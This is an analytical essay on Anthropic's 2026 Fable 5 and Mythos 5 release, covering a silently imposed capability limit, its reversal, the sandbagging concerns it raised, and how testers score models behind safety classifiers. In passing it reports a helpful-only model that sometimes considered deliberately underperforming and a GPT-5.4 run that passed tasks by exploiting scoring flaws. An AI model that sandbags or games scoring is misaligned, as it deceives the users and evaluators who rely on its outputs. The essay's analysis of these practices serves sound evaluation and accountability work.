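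The restriction applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development". Anthropic's examples were building systems that prepare and run a model's initial training, building infrastructure that spreads training over many computers, and designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less effectively, without switching to another model or notifying the user.

The system card named some ways of doing this, though only as examples. The vendor can alter the prompt before the model processes it, adjust the model's internal signals with steering vectors, or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. If Anthropic had used fine-tuning, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would no longer have had exactly the same weights when answering those requests.

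| Topic | What Fable 5 did in the apps at launch | Was the user told? | Did Anthropic announce vetted access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Passed the request to Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes, through Glasswing |
| Biology and chemistry | Passed the request to Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes, for selected researchers |
| Distillation | Passed the request to Opus 4.8 | Yes | No |
| Frontier AI development | Gave a weakened answer itself | No | No |

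Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. It could have affected a large share of those organisations' requests, depending on how much they used the service. The share would have been up to 30 percent if they produced 0.1 percent of all traffic, but at most 3 percent if they were heavy users and produced 1 percent.

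The company gave a safety reason, saying it worried about speeding up AI development in general, and especially about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. It added that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical limit would work against "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

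Willison (2026), in a post the day after the launch, thought this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

### The reversal

Researchers found the passage within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects reactions from people who rarely agree with one another. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "appalling" and anti-science. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, thought concentrating such capabilities would slow scientific progress.

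Most of this anger was about AI research and secrecy rather than the other safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* objected only to the silent limit. It called the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them and was consistent in doing so.

Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, repeating a phrase the company had used in April about lowering Claude Code's default effort. Flagged requests about frontier AI development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API users would get a reason for each refusal, but the topic stayed restricted. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

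The amended system card appeared on June 11 with a list of the changes. Anthropic deleted a footnote about how well aligned a model with the silent limit would be. The footnote had been in a passage about the risk that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers. The passage had needed it because a rival would have trouble telling a model whose developer made it secretly do worse work from one that did so for its own reasons.

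### Does a safeguard work better when nobody sees it?

People who try to get round a visible safeguard learn something each time it stops them. They learn much less from a slightly disappointing answer, because the model might just have done badly. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggests this as a likely reason for hiding the safeguards, although its conclusions are critical of Anthropic.

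Anthropic's explanation, in the statement Willison quotes, was mainly about speed and precision. The company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said an invisible one can be narrower, so it could release one quickly with very few false positives.

This argument is better than it may sound. The safety margin around the cybersecurity classifiers exists partly because people search for the boundary. If they can't tell where the boundary is, a vendor needs a smaller margin, and fewer harmless requests get caught. When Anthropic reversed the policy, it warned that users might see more false positives. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had already had a request moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that they wouldn't have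 known about the switch without the notice.

The claim that a silent limit is narrow depends entirely on the vendor's figures. When a safeguard is visible, users can compare experiences and complain that it triggers too often. Users could not check whether the silent limit affected 0.03 percent of traffic or 3 percent, or whether it grew later.

Silence about the limit also may not fool its intended targets for long. Another commenter argued that a well-resourced Chinese lab would study the pattern, recognise the weakened answers and treat them as refusals, leaving only ordinary users deceived. Someone replied that a lab that had never seen Mythos do AI research at full strength might not find the difference so obvious. That's a fair point, but a lab doesn't have to recognise the limit to avoid it. It can try several models on its own work and keep whichever does best, so it would soon replace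 a badly weakened Fable 5 with a rival's product.

If silent safeguards work so well, it is odd that Anthropic didn't use them against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a successful jailbreak could do more immediate harm. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises this puzzle without solving it. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic had already spent months improving the classifiers for those areas, so it didn't need to hide them. Another possible reason is that a silently weakened answer can be dangerous. If a company asks a model to check its software and is told there is nothing to fix, it may leave a serious security hole open, whereas an honest refusal would have sent it to another tool.

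### Errors that nobody can report

The same problem affects researchers. If Fable 5 had refused to help with a training experiment, the researcher would have lost an hour and used something else, whereas a plausible but poor answer might have made the experiment fail and led the researcher to abandon a good idea. Anthropic said that Claude would still respond helpfully and that the limit would otherwise barely change its behaviour, so there is no reason to think the company planned to insert errors. But a weaker answer can still mislead someone who assumes it is the model's best.

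Hiding safeguards also removes a source of corrections, because users can't complain about a false positive they never notice. Users complained when earlier Claude models refused too much, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* credits those complaints with helping to make the safeguards more precise.

Anthropic could also have looked for such errors by having its staff review flagged requests. It required 30 days' retention of all traffic on Mythos-class models, partly to identify false positives. But a reviewer often couldn't tell whether a request about training infrastructure came from a safety researcher or a rival, whereas the researcher would have known at once that something was wrong. Without complaints, the company would also have been under less pressure to fix anything.

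The history of the visible biology safeguards modestly supports the critics. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on August 7, less than two months after the launch, that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. Most of the improvement was for everyday health and educational questions. Anthropic might have made the same improvement using only its own records, but thousands of annoyed users surely made it more urgent.

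### Distrust beyond the targeted users

The silent limit would have affected very few requests, but far more people had reason to wonder whether it would affect theirs. The boundary between frontier development and other AI research is blurred, since work on making models safer often involves training them too. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes conversations with many of the author's friends who do safety research. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the limit, and they were very reluctant to use Fable 5 at all.

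A company that sells several versions of a product needs customers to know what the cheaper one lacks. Anthropic, by contrast, announced that some answers would be worse but did not say which ones, so users could suspect that any bad answer about machine learning had been made worse on purpose.

Defenders could reply that Anthropic's honesty caused this distrust, since researchers would have kept using Fable 5 without worrying if the system card had omitted the policy. They would have, but only until somebody leaked it. Customers would then have had reason to doubt every answer on every subject. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the policy, even on page 13, but users still can't tell from the disclosure whether to rely on a particular answer.

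### Safety reasons and competitive ones

A vendor that restricts its rivals for safety reasons also gains from restricting them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* inferred that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China, using Claude to build competing models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the episode strengthened the argument that safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

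Some details support the competitive interpretation. Anthropic justified the limit partly by its ban on competing models, and the amended system card still has a heading that mentions "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic said it was worried about developers who might lack adequate safeguards. It planned vetted access for security companies and biologists, but announced none for AI developers with good safety practices. An exception for those developers would have been the natural one if a lack of safeguards was the main problem.

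Anthropic's other stated worry, about the overall pace of AI development, better explains the missing exception, because even a careful rival speeds up development. But Anthropic speeds it up too, and the limit didn't apply to its own researchers. That exemption is defensible only if one believes that progress at Anthropic is safer than progress elsewhere, which its rivals dispute.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, is more relaxed about the motive. It suggests that Anthropic may have had both reasons and that either would be legitimate, since a company doesn't have to help its competitors. It sees imposing the limits silently as the serious mistake. This seems right about the ordinary commercial question, because customers expect a vendor to tell them what it won't sell them, even if they don't expect it to help rivals for free.

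The competitive motive makes secrecy harder to defend. The silent limit fits Besanson's model, in which a vendor weakens the service it sells to competitors, better than it fits damaged-goods pricing, because no customer could pay to remove the limit. A vendor with that incentive is a poor judge of how broad its hidden limit should be. If the limit is visible, customers who aren't competitors can at least show that it was applied to them by mistake.

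### The conflict with Claude's constitution

Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude that describes the values and behaviour it tries to train into the model. According to *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, Anthropic uses the constitution to ask Claude to help to the best of its ability or to make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. Forethought thinks the silent limit plausibly violated this.

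Anthropic could answer that the constitution describes how it wants the model to behave, not everything the company may do with the model. A steering vector doesn't make Claude deceive anyone, and Claude might still be doing its best with the abilities it has left. This defence is much weaker if Anthropic altered the prompt to tell Claude to hold back and not admit it, since Claude could not have followed both that instruction and the constitution.

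In either case the user would have got the same kind of answer. Anthropic publishes a constitution partly to tell the public what to expect from Claude, which the public uses only through Anthropic's products. A promise about the trained model is of little use to customers if the company can reverse its effect while the model is running. Anthropic's statement in April that it never intentionally degrades its models had the same weakness.

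Forethought is more concerned about what this makes possible than about Fable 5. A company could train a model to be impartial and then make it favour one government whenever a classifier detected certain topics. It could apply the change to a single political party or person and remove it the next day. Once a company can do this, governments might press it to do so, as they have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain posts.

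### A pledge and a system spec

To prevent this, Forethought proposes that AI companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under particular conditions. The pledge would give employees who discovered such an intervention a clear reason to blow the whistle. Companies would also have to disclose any permitted interventions prominently.

Anthropic's original policy might have complied with this pledge's main promise, because the company had disclosed the intervention. It would have failed the prominence requirement, since Forethought rules out burying such disclosures in an unfamiliar section of a system card. But a company could satisfy both by announcing a silent limit on its home page and still never tell users when the limit applied. A stronger pledge would require notice on each affected answer.

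However, a promise never to alter answers invisibly would be too broad, because it would rule out watermarking. Since August 2026, a European code of practice has required Anthropic to watermark text from its new models. The watermark is a statistical pattern that readers can't see, and Anthropic says it doesn't affect quality. Forethought's wording permits the watermark because it applies to everyone and Anthropic has announced it.

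Forethought's other proposal addresses the gap between model and product. Developers publish "model specs", such as Claude's constitution, which describe how a model should behave. A company could declare that its spec applies equally to every product built around the model, or it could add a "system spec" describing how the whole system operates. Abraham and Bucknall's proposal to disclose each change to prompts, classifiers and routing would complement this, because customers would learn what had changed as well as what should never change under the system spec.

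Outsiders would struggle to check either promise. Suppose a hidden limit affects 0.03 percent of requests, and an auditor sends 1,000 ordinary ones. The chance that even one of them triggers it is

1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26 percent,

and the auditor probably couldn't recognise that one weakened answer. Somebody who suspected a limit on a particular topic could concentrate on that topic, but would still need an unrestricted version for comparison. Forethought accepts that voluntary pledges give rather weak protection and expects third parties to verify them eventually. Until then, they would depend on employees being willing to speak up.

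### Vetted access since June

Anthropic offers its most dangerous capabilities only to approved customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that OpenAI has a similar system for its models with strong hacking skills, and gives unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Such tiers don't depend on secrecy, because a hacker who knows that the better version exists still has to get through the vetting.

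Vetting can also be more precise than a classifier, because it uses information that a request doesn't contain. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its systems, may type the same words as a criminal, and the vendor can tell them apart only by finding out who they are. But a small firm or an independent researcher may have no easy way to prove good intentions, and foreigners may not be eligible at all.

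Anthropic originally planned to lift restrictions one field at a time, so that the biology safeguards would be removed for approved biologists while the cybersecurity ones stayed in place. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that by September 2026 the Life Sciences Verification Program had enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government. The Cyber Verification Program was still offering Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards, with Mythos-class models to follow. At that point, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

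Anthropic also gave ordinary customers more access to cybersecurity capabilities. Fable 5.1 could look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 had usually refused to do, though it still passed requests to write exploits to an Opus model. Claude Code users could expect the cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60 percent less often. Customers could also benefit from Mythos 5.1 without direct access to it, because Anthropic used it to run Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs.

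These changes fit the safety explanation fairly well. A vendor using the classifiers to sell upgrades would have charged for removing them, but Anthropic relaxed them for everyone and kept the list price of Fable 5.1 the same. It has been less forthcoming about the safeguard for AI development, which caused the outcry in June. Its announcement of Fable 5.1 doesn't mention that safeguard, though it discusses the ones for biology, cybersecurity and distillation in some detail.

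Anthropic kept the same arrangement for the next versions, released on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again describes a single underlying model, and both products now cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the two verification programmes, which Anthropic had recently expanded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, finds that the products differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos 5.2, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

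## What a test of a limited tier measures

In June 2026, the same hacking question could get an answer from Opus 4.8 in Claude's app, a refusal through the API, or an answer from Mythos 5 for a Project Glasswing partner. Testers in these three positions would have reached different views of how capable Anthropic's new model was.

### Which capability matters to whom

The right test of a model's capability depends on who is asking. They may want to know the model's underlying capability, the deployed capability of one tier, or what the model achieves at a stated level of effort and cost.

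| Who is asking | What they need to know | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessor | How much harm the model could help someone do | The model without filters or refusals, with good tools and a large budget |
| Buyer | How well a plan handles their own work, and at what cost | The tier as sold, including its fallback and effort limits |
| Regulator | Whether the model is dangerous, and whether claims about the product are true | Both |

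A risk assessor needs to know the model's underlying capability because limits can fail. A user may find a jailbreak, and someone who steals the weights gets the model without its classifiers. Anthropic thought that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. An assessor who tested only Fable 5 would learn little about what that state would gain. The assessor also needs to test how hard the safeguards are to break.

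A buyer mainly needs to know what the product can do. A regulator may also need to know what the underlying model can do, and can misjudge one by relying on evidence about the other. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to demand evidence that supports the specific claim a company makes. A low score for Fable 5 on a hacking test is evidence that the product gives ordinary users little help with hacking, but not that the model is bad at hacking.

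### How independent testers scored Fable 5

Outside testers could buy Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, so they had to decide how to score a task when a classifier intervened. They could count Opus 4.8's answer, mark the task as failed or exclude it.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before launch at maximum effort and included Opus 4.8's answers in the score. Together, the two models scored 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, about 5 points more than any other company's best model. Opus 4.8 answered about 8 percent of the tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic's figure of under 5 percent was for its customers' sessions, and science questions are probably less common in most customers' sessions than in the index.

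Fable 5 refused so many requests through the API that Vals AI, which also tests models independently, ran it with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the refusals mainly affected four benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Vals AI also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, Fable 5 ranked second with the fallback, at 93.18 percent, and 94th without it, at 55.56 percent.

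Both GPQA scores measure Fable 5's deployed capability, but for different users. The 93.18 percent score is the better guide for people using Claude's app, and the 55.56 percent score is the better guide for developers who had not set up a fallback.

This difference almost disappears in the average across many subjects. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall Vals Index score from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. A law firm could ignore that change, but relying on the same average would have badly misled a chemistry department.

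The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning with puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it didn't want its private questions to fall under the 30-day retention rule in Anthropic's terms of sale. Fable 5 is therefore missing from the foundation's leaderboard for a reason unrelated to anything the model did.

Even careful testers can miss a switch between models. Claude Code recorded each fallback in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so anyone who read only the answers would have credited Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since added fallback tracking to Inspect, its testing software. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a refusal without a fallback typically scores zero, "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task".

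Inspect's fallback option works only through Anthropic's API. On the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Inspect ignores the setting and shows a warning. Two testers could run the same questions on Fable 5 with the same settings and get very different scores because they bought access from different companies. When a tester does use the fallback, Anthropic no longer reports which kind of topic triggered the classifier.

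### Taking a blended score apart

A score that combines two models' answers is a weighted average. Let *r* be the share of tasks that the classifiers divert, *a* the first model's score on the tasks it keeps, and *b* the fallback model's score on the diverted ones. The blended score is

*S* = (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*.

If the tester counts refusals as failures, the second term disappears and the score is (1 − *r*)*a*. The two scores differ by *rb*, the points the fallback model contributed.

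On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.8 contributed 93.18 − 55.56 = 37.62 points. To work out how many questions Fable 5 refused, assume that each model was equally accurate on its own share. Then *a* and *b* are both 93.18 percent, and

1 − *r* = 55.56 / 93.18 ≈ 0.60,

so Fable 5 refused about 40 percent of the questions. The assumption hardly matters here. Opus 4.8 can't have got more than 100 percent of its questions right, so it must have received at least 37.6 percent of them. By the same reasoning, Fable 5 must have kept at least 55.6 percent, which puts the refused share between 37.6 and 44.4 percent, as long as both scores come from the same set of answers.

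When the classifiers divert few tasks, the blended score is a fairly good guide to the first model's own performance. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Artificial Analysis recorded a score of 53 percent with 9 percent of tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score on the remaining questions was between 48 percent, if Opus 4.8 got all of its questions right, and 58 percent, if it got them all wrong, and was probably near the middle of that range.

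None of this gives the underlying capability, because nobody outside knows how the unrestricted model would have done on the diverted tasks. If it would have scored *m* on them, the blended score falls short of the full model's score by

*r*(*m* − *b*).

On GPQA Diamond this gap is small even though *r* is large, because Opus 4.8 answers such questions almost as well as any model could. If both models were equally accurate on their own shares of the questions, a perfect Mythos 5 would have added less than 3 points. The gap is large for hacking. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tasks such as developing exploits, and that the classifiers make Fable 5 perform about as well as Opus 4.8. Testing only Fable 5 would therefore show how good the older Opus 4.8 is at hacking.

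### A discrepancy in *Agents' Last Exam*

The formula can also be used to check published figures. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on long professional tasks contributed by experts, such as reconstructing a game or preparing instructions for a machine tool, with up to five hours for each task. In Claude Code, Fable 5 fully completed 22.0 percent of the public tasks and Opus 4.8 completed 15.8 percent. GPT-5.5 completed 24.0 percent in OpenAI's Codex.

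*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* adds a breakdown. Fable 5 completed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The article also says that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of tasks. These figures don't fit together. For a weighted average of 22.8 and 17.6 to equal 22.0, the diverted share has to be

(22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6) ≈ 15 percent.

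Rounding could move the 15 percent estimate to between 13 and 17 percent, but not to 35, which would have lowered the overall score to 21.0. Sun and colleagues' table confirms that the score was 22.0. Perhaps the 35 percent includes every task on which a classifier triggered at any point, while the 17.6 percent covers only some of those tasks. Until someone publishes the counts, 15 percent is the safer estimate of how much the fallback affected the score.

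The test had too few diverted tasks to establish that the switch to Opus 4.8 lowered Fable 5's score on them by about 5 points. GPT-5.5's results suggest that the diverted tasks were not harder than the others. It completed 23.8 percent of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 24.0 percent of all tasks, so it must have done slightly better on the diverted ones. However, 15 percent of the 152 public tasks is only about 23, and one or two lucky passes among so few would change these results. The gap of 2 points between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 is also well within what chance could produce.

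### Why the remaining tasks are not a random sample

A tester who wants to measure Fable 5 alone might drop every task on which a classifier intervened. The remaining tasks would be a biased sample, because classifiers intervene based on topic, and topics differ in difficulty. Fable 5's advantage over older models also varies by topic, and the classifiers cover areas where Anthropic thinks that advantage could be dangerous.

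The software company Tessl tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on everyday coding tasks. On the 917 tasks that both completed, Fable 5 scored 92.9 points and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0. Tessl excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If Fable 5 had received zero for those tasks and Opus 4.8 had matched its average on them, Opus 4.8 would have led by 92.0 to 90.3. If the refused tasks had instead been passed to Opus 4.8 as a fallback, Fable 5 would have kept its lead. The relevant comparison for someone choosing between the models depends on how their own setup handles refusals.

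Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to separate the flagged tasks from the rest. In September, Vals AI tested the model with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, and reported its scores both with the fallbacks' help and with every flagged task counted as a failure. The table shows what those percentages imply for two benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests command-line work, and SRE Bench covers site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.

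| Benchmark | Tasks with a fallback | Passed with a fallback | Passed without one | Score with fallbacks | Score counting them as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 16 of 23 (70%) | 211 of 244 (86%) | 85.0% | 79.0% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 32 of 195 (16%) | 28 of 67 (42%) | 22.9% | 10.7% |

On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 passed 42 percent of the tasks it did alone, but those were barely a quarter of the total. Applying that rate to the whole benchmark would almost double the product's actual score. That estimate might also be too high for the underlying model, since the flagged tasks could be harder for any model. Testers could check by giving all 262 tasks to Opus 5 alone. If Opus 5 did much worse on the flagged tasks, their difficulty would explain at least part of the gap.

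### The same name after a change of safeguards

A test of a limited tier can go out of date without any change to the model. When Fable 5 returned in July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, the AI data company Mercor repeated two of its tests. *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that the original version scored 65.5 percent on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, with a margin of error of 6.2 points. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the new version scored 54.8 percent, and its lead over Opus 4.8 had roughly halved.

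Nearly all of the loss came from the half of the benchmark in which the model diagnoses faults using records from running software. Its score there fell from 69.67 to 50.33 percent. In the other half, where the model builds connections between systems, the score fell by only 2 points. On Mercor's separate benchmark of legal, banking and consulting work, it fell only from 43.6 to 43.3 percent.

This pattern is good evidence that the classifier was responsible, as Mercor believes. If Anthropic had weakened the model overall, the consulting and legal work would probably have suffered too. Diagnosing faults also resembles the debugging work that the new classifier was known to flag by mistake. A count of fallbacks on each task would show whether the classifier was responsible.

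In August Anthropic loosened the biology classifiers, and by then flagged biology requests were going to Opus 5. These changes affected both *r* and *b* in the formula, so the 40 percent refusal rate on GPQA Diamond describes Fable 5 in June but probably not a few months later. A score for a limited tier therefore needs a date and the name of the fallback model.

### How Anthropic chose what to test

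Anthropic could test versions that outsiders couldn't buy. For its system card, it used Mythos 5 to measure the model's underlying capability and Fable 5 to measure what ordinary users would experience, and it labelled each result accordingly.

Even with the classifiers removed, Mythos 5 might have declined to help with a weapons exercise that it was capable of completing, because it is trained to refuse harmful requests. For some of the most important tests, Anthropic therefore used a helpful-only version, which lacks that training. These tests were expert attempts to misuse the model, trials with biologists and chemists, and automated tests on known biological weapons. Anthropic used the final Mythos 5 for automated tests related to new biological weapons and for the exercise on protecting crops, because refusals were unlikely to lower those scores.

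The choice makes sense, but the helpful-only version came from an earlier stage of training, and Anthropic didn't directly compare its performance with the final model's. It expected the two to be broadly similar in the capabilities that matter for risk. It could have checked this by giving both versions difficult but harmless biology questions, which neither would have had reason to refuse. The helpful-only version also sometimes considered refusing or deliberately underperforming, though Anthropic didn't think this affected its conclusions.

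The testers' skill also affects the result. In the chemistry trials, Anthropic found that people with more expertise, who were better at drawing out the model's abilities, got more from it. Experts also had trouble getting it to suggest anything beyond the published literature unless they used specialised prompts. Less skilled testers could have made the same model look safer.

Developers have not always reported both kinds of result. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should test models before and after adding safeguards. It criticises Anthropic for reporting dangerous capabilities only for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, which left readers unable to tell how much the safeguards helped. It also criticises Google for reporting only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards in place, so readers couldn't tell whether the model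 lacked a dangerous skill or declined to use it.

The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 does much better on this. In September, Anthropic again tested Mythos 5.1 alongside a helpful-only version. It also found that the safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests, though that result applies to the app, not to everything built on the model.

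### How scores rise with effort and budget

Even with every safeguard removed, a test doesn't give a single score for underlying capability, because the score also depends on reasoning effort. In April 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation measured OpenAI's o3 at 41 percent with low effort and 53 percent with medium effort on its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The difference can be much larger on long tasks. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Anthropic's new model family scored 11.5 percent at low effort and 30.9 percent at maximum effort on FrontierCode, a test of realistic programming work. GPT-5.5 scored between about 5 and 6 percent at every effort level.

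Anthropic's lead over GPT-5.5 grew from about 6 points at low effort to about 25 at maximum effort. Fable 5 has five effort levels, according to *Behold Mythos!*, another article in The Batch. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI both tested it at the highest level, which many customers never use. Some customers, such as ChatGPT Plus subscribers in the ordinary chat app, can't use a model's top setting, so a score at that level doesn't describe the product they bought.

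Test results also depend on the token budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests in which UK AISI had models attack simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the top of that range. OpenAI concludes that such a result should count as performance at a given budget or as a lower bound, not as the model's limit.

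OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attack works 2 percent of the time and each attempt costs $50, one success costs $2,500 on average, and an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87 percent chance of at least one. A criminal gang that expects a large ransom can easily afford $2,500, so the 2 percent success rate could be falsely reassuring on its own.

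Extra effort doesn't always improve a model's performance. In a correction to the system card, Anthropic noted that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, which simulates running a small business, at high rather than maximum effort. Sun and colleagues found that agents which used more money, time or tokens did not reliably do better. A risk assessor should therefore try several settings and report the best result, instead of assuming the one that uses the most resources is the strongest.

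The software around the model, called a harness, can matter as much as effort. It gives the model tools, tracks its work and handles failures. A model doesn't necessarily perform best in its own vendor's harness. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 completed 7.2 percent of tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 20.5 percent in OpenClaw, which works with many companies' models. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 completed 13.2 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code and 20.4 percent in Cursor, a rival coding tool.

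A higher score can also exaggerate capability. OpenAI's playbook describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by how long a human would take. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Reviewers found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and excluding those successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. Testers who push a model harder need to check more carefully how it succeeded.

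The most useful results for buyers combine score, effort and cost. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports later figures from Artificial Analysis: Fable 5, at maximum effort with fallback, scored 60 points and cost $2.75 per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum effort, scored 59 and cost $1.54. Few buyers would pay almost 80 percent more for one point unless Fable 5 were much better at their work.

The labelling of benchmark results has also improved. By November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* listed the harness for every entry and the effort level for most of them. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, completed 45.9 percent of 122 tasks at high effort.

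### Do the most expensive modes get their own safety tests?

If more computation makes a model more capable, a plan that includes extra computation could be riskier than the version the vendor tested. OpenAI and Google handled this differently in 2025. In June, OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more computation on each answer, and referred readers to the system card for o3 because the underlying model was the same. In August, Google published a separate model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which it sold only on its most expensive plan. Google reported that Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

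Sharing weights is a good reason to expect similar behaviour, but not equal capability. OpenAI's approach would be sound if its tests had given o3 at least as much computation as o3-pro customers could buy. For any mode that a vendor doesn't test separately, the system card should state the most computation the tests used, so readers can compare it with what the top plan offers. A mode that only returns the same answers faster matters less, although it could let an attacker make more attempts in a day.

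### When the tested version is better than the released one

A test can also make a product look better than it is. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score that put it second on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. But Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model it released for download. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked about 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it tightened its own rules.

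Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, but many readers saw only the ranking. The ranking misled mainly buyers and developers, who expected a better chatbot than the one they could download. Readers need to know the exact configuration tested as well as the model's name, whether the test overstates or understates the model's ability.

### What the standards ask for

A weak test matters most when a company uses the result to decide which precautions to take. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies for their most advanced models. The policies METR studied set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons. A model that crosses a threshold only with good tools and a large budget could score below it in a careless test.

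Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should use state-of-the-art elicitation, such as adjusting computation and tools or fine-tuning the model. The tests should match what people likely to misuse the model could do and reflect how the developer expects people to use it. Testing for dangerous capabilities only on a filtered tier at its default effort would not meet this standard.

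OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, is voluntary advice for outside evaluators. It matches the setup to the claim:

- To show what a system can do, evaluators should use the strongest realistic combination of harness, tools and budget.
- To compare systems, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either the same harness or a standard set of harnesses.
- To show that safeguards work, they should attack them as strongly as a realistic adversary could, within a stated budget.

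Under the playbook, evaluators should also name the reasoning setting and safeguards they tested and report how many results were spoiled by refusals. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI did most of this for Fable 5. Their scores are good for comparing products, but couldn't meet the standard for measuring underlying capability because neither evaluator had access to a version without the safeguards.

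OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run its models in Codex at least once, which makes sense for learning what customers are likely to see. But in Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 did almost three times as well in OpenClaw as in Codex, so an evaluator who used only Codex would have missed most of what it could do. GPT-5.5 did better in Codex, with 24.0 percent against 21.1 percent in OpenClaw, so evaluators can't assume that the best harness for one model will be best for the next.

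Searching for the strongest setup also costs more than many outside testers can afford. One pass through the three difficulty levels of *Agents' Last Exam* with Fable 5 cost about $2,400. If the cost rose in proportion to the budget, a tenfold increase like the one UK AISI tried would raise it to about $24,000 for one model in one harness.

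## Sandbagging by developers and by models

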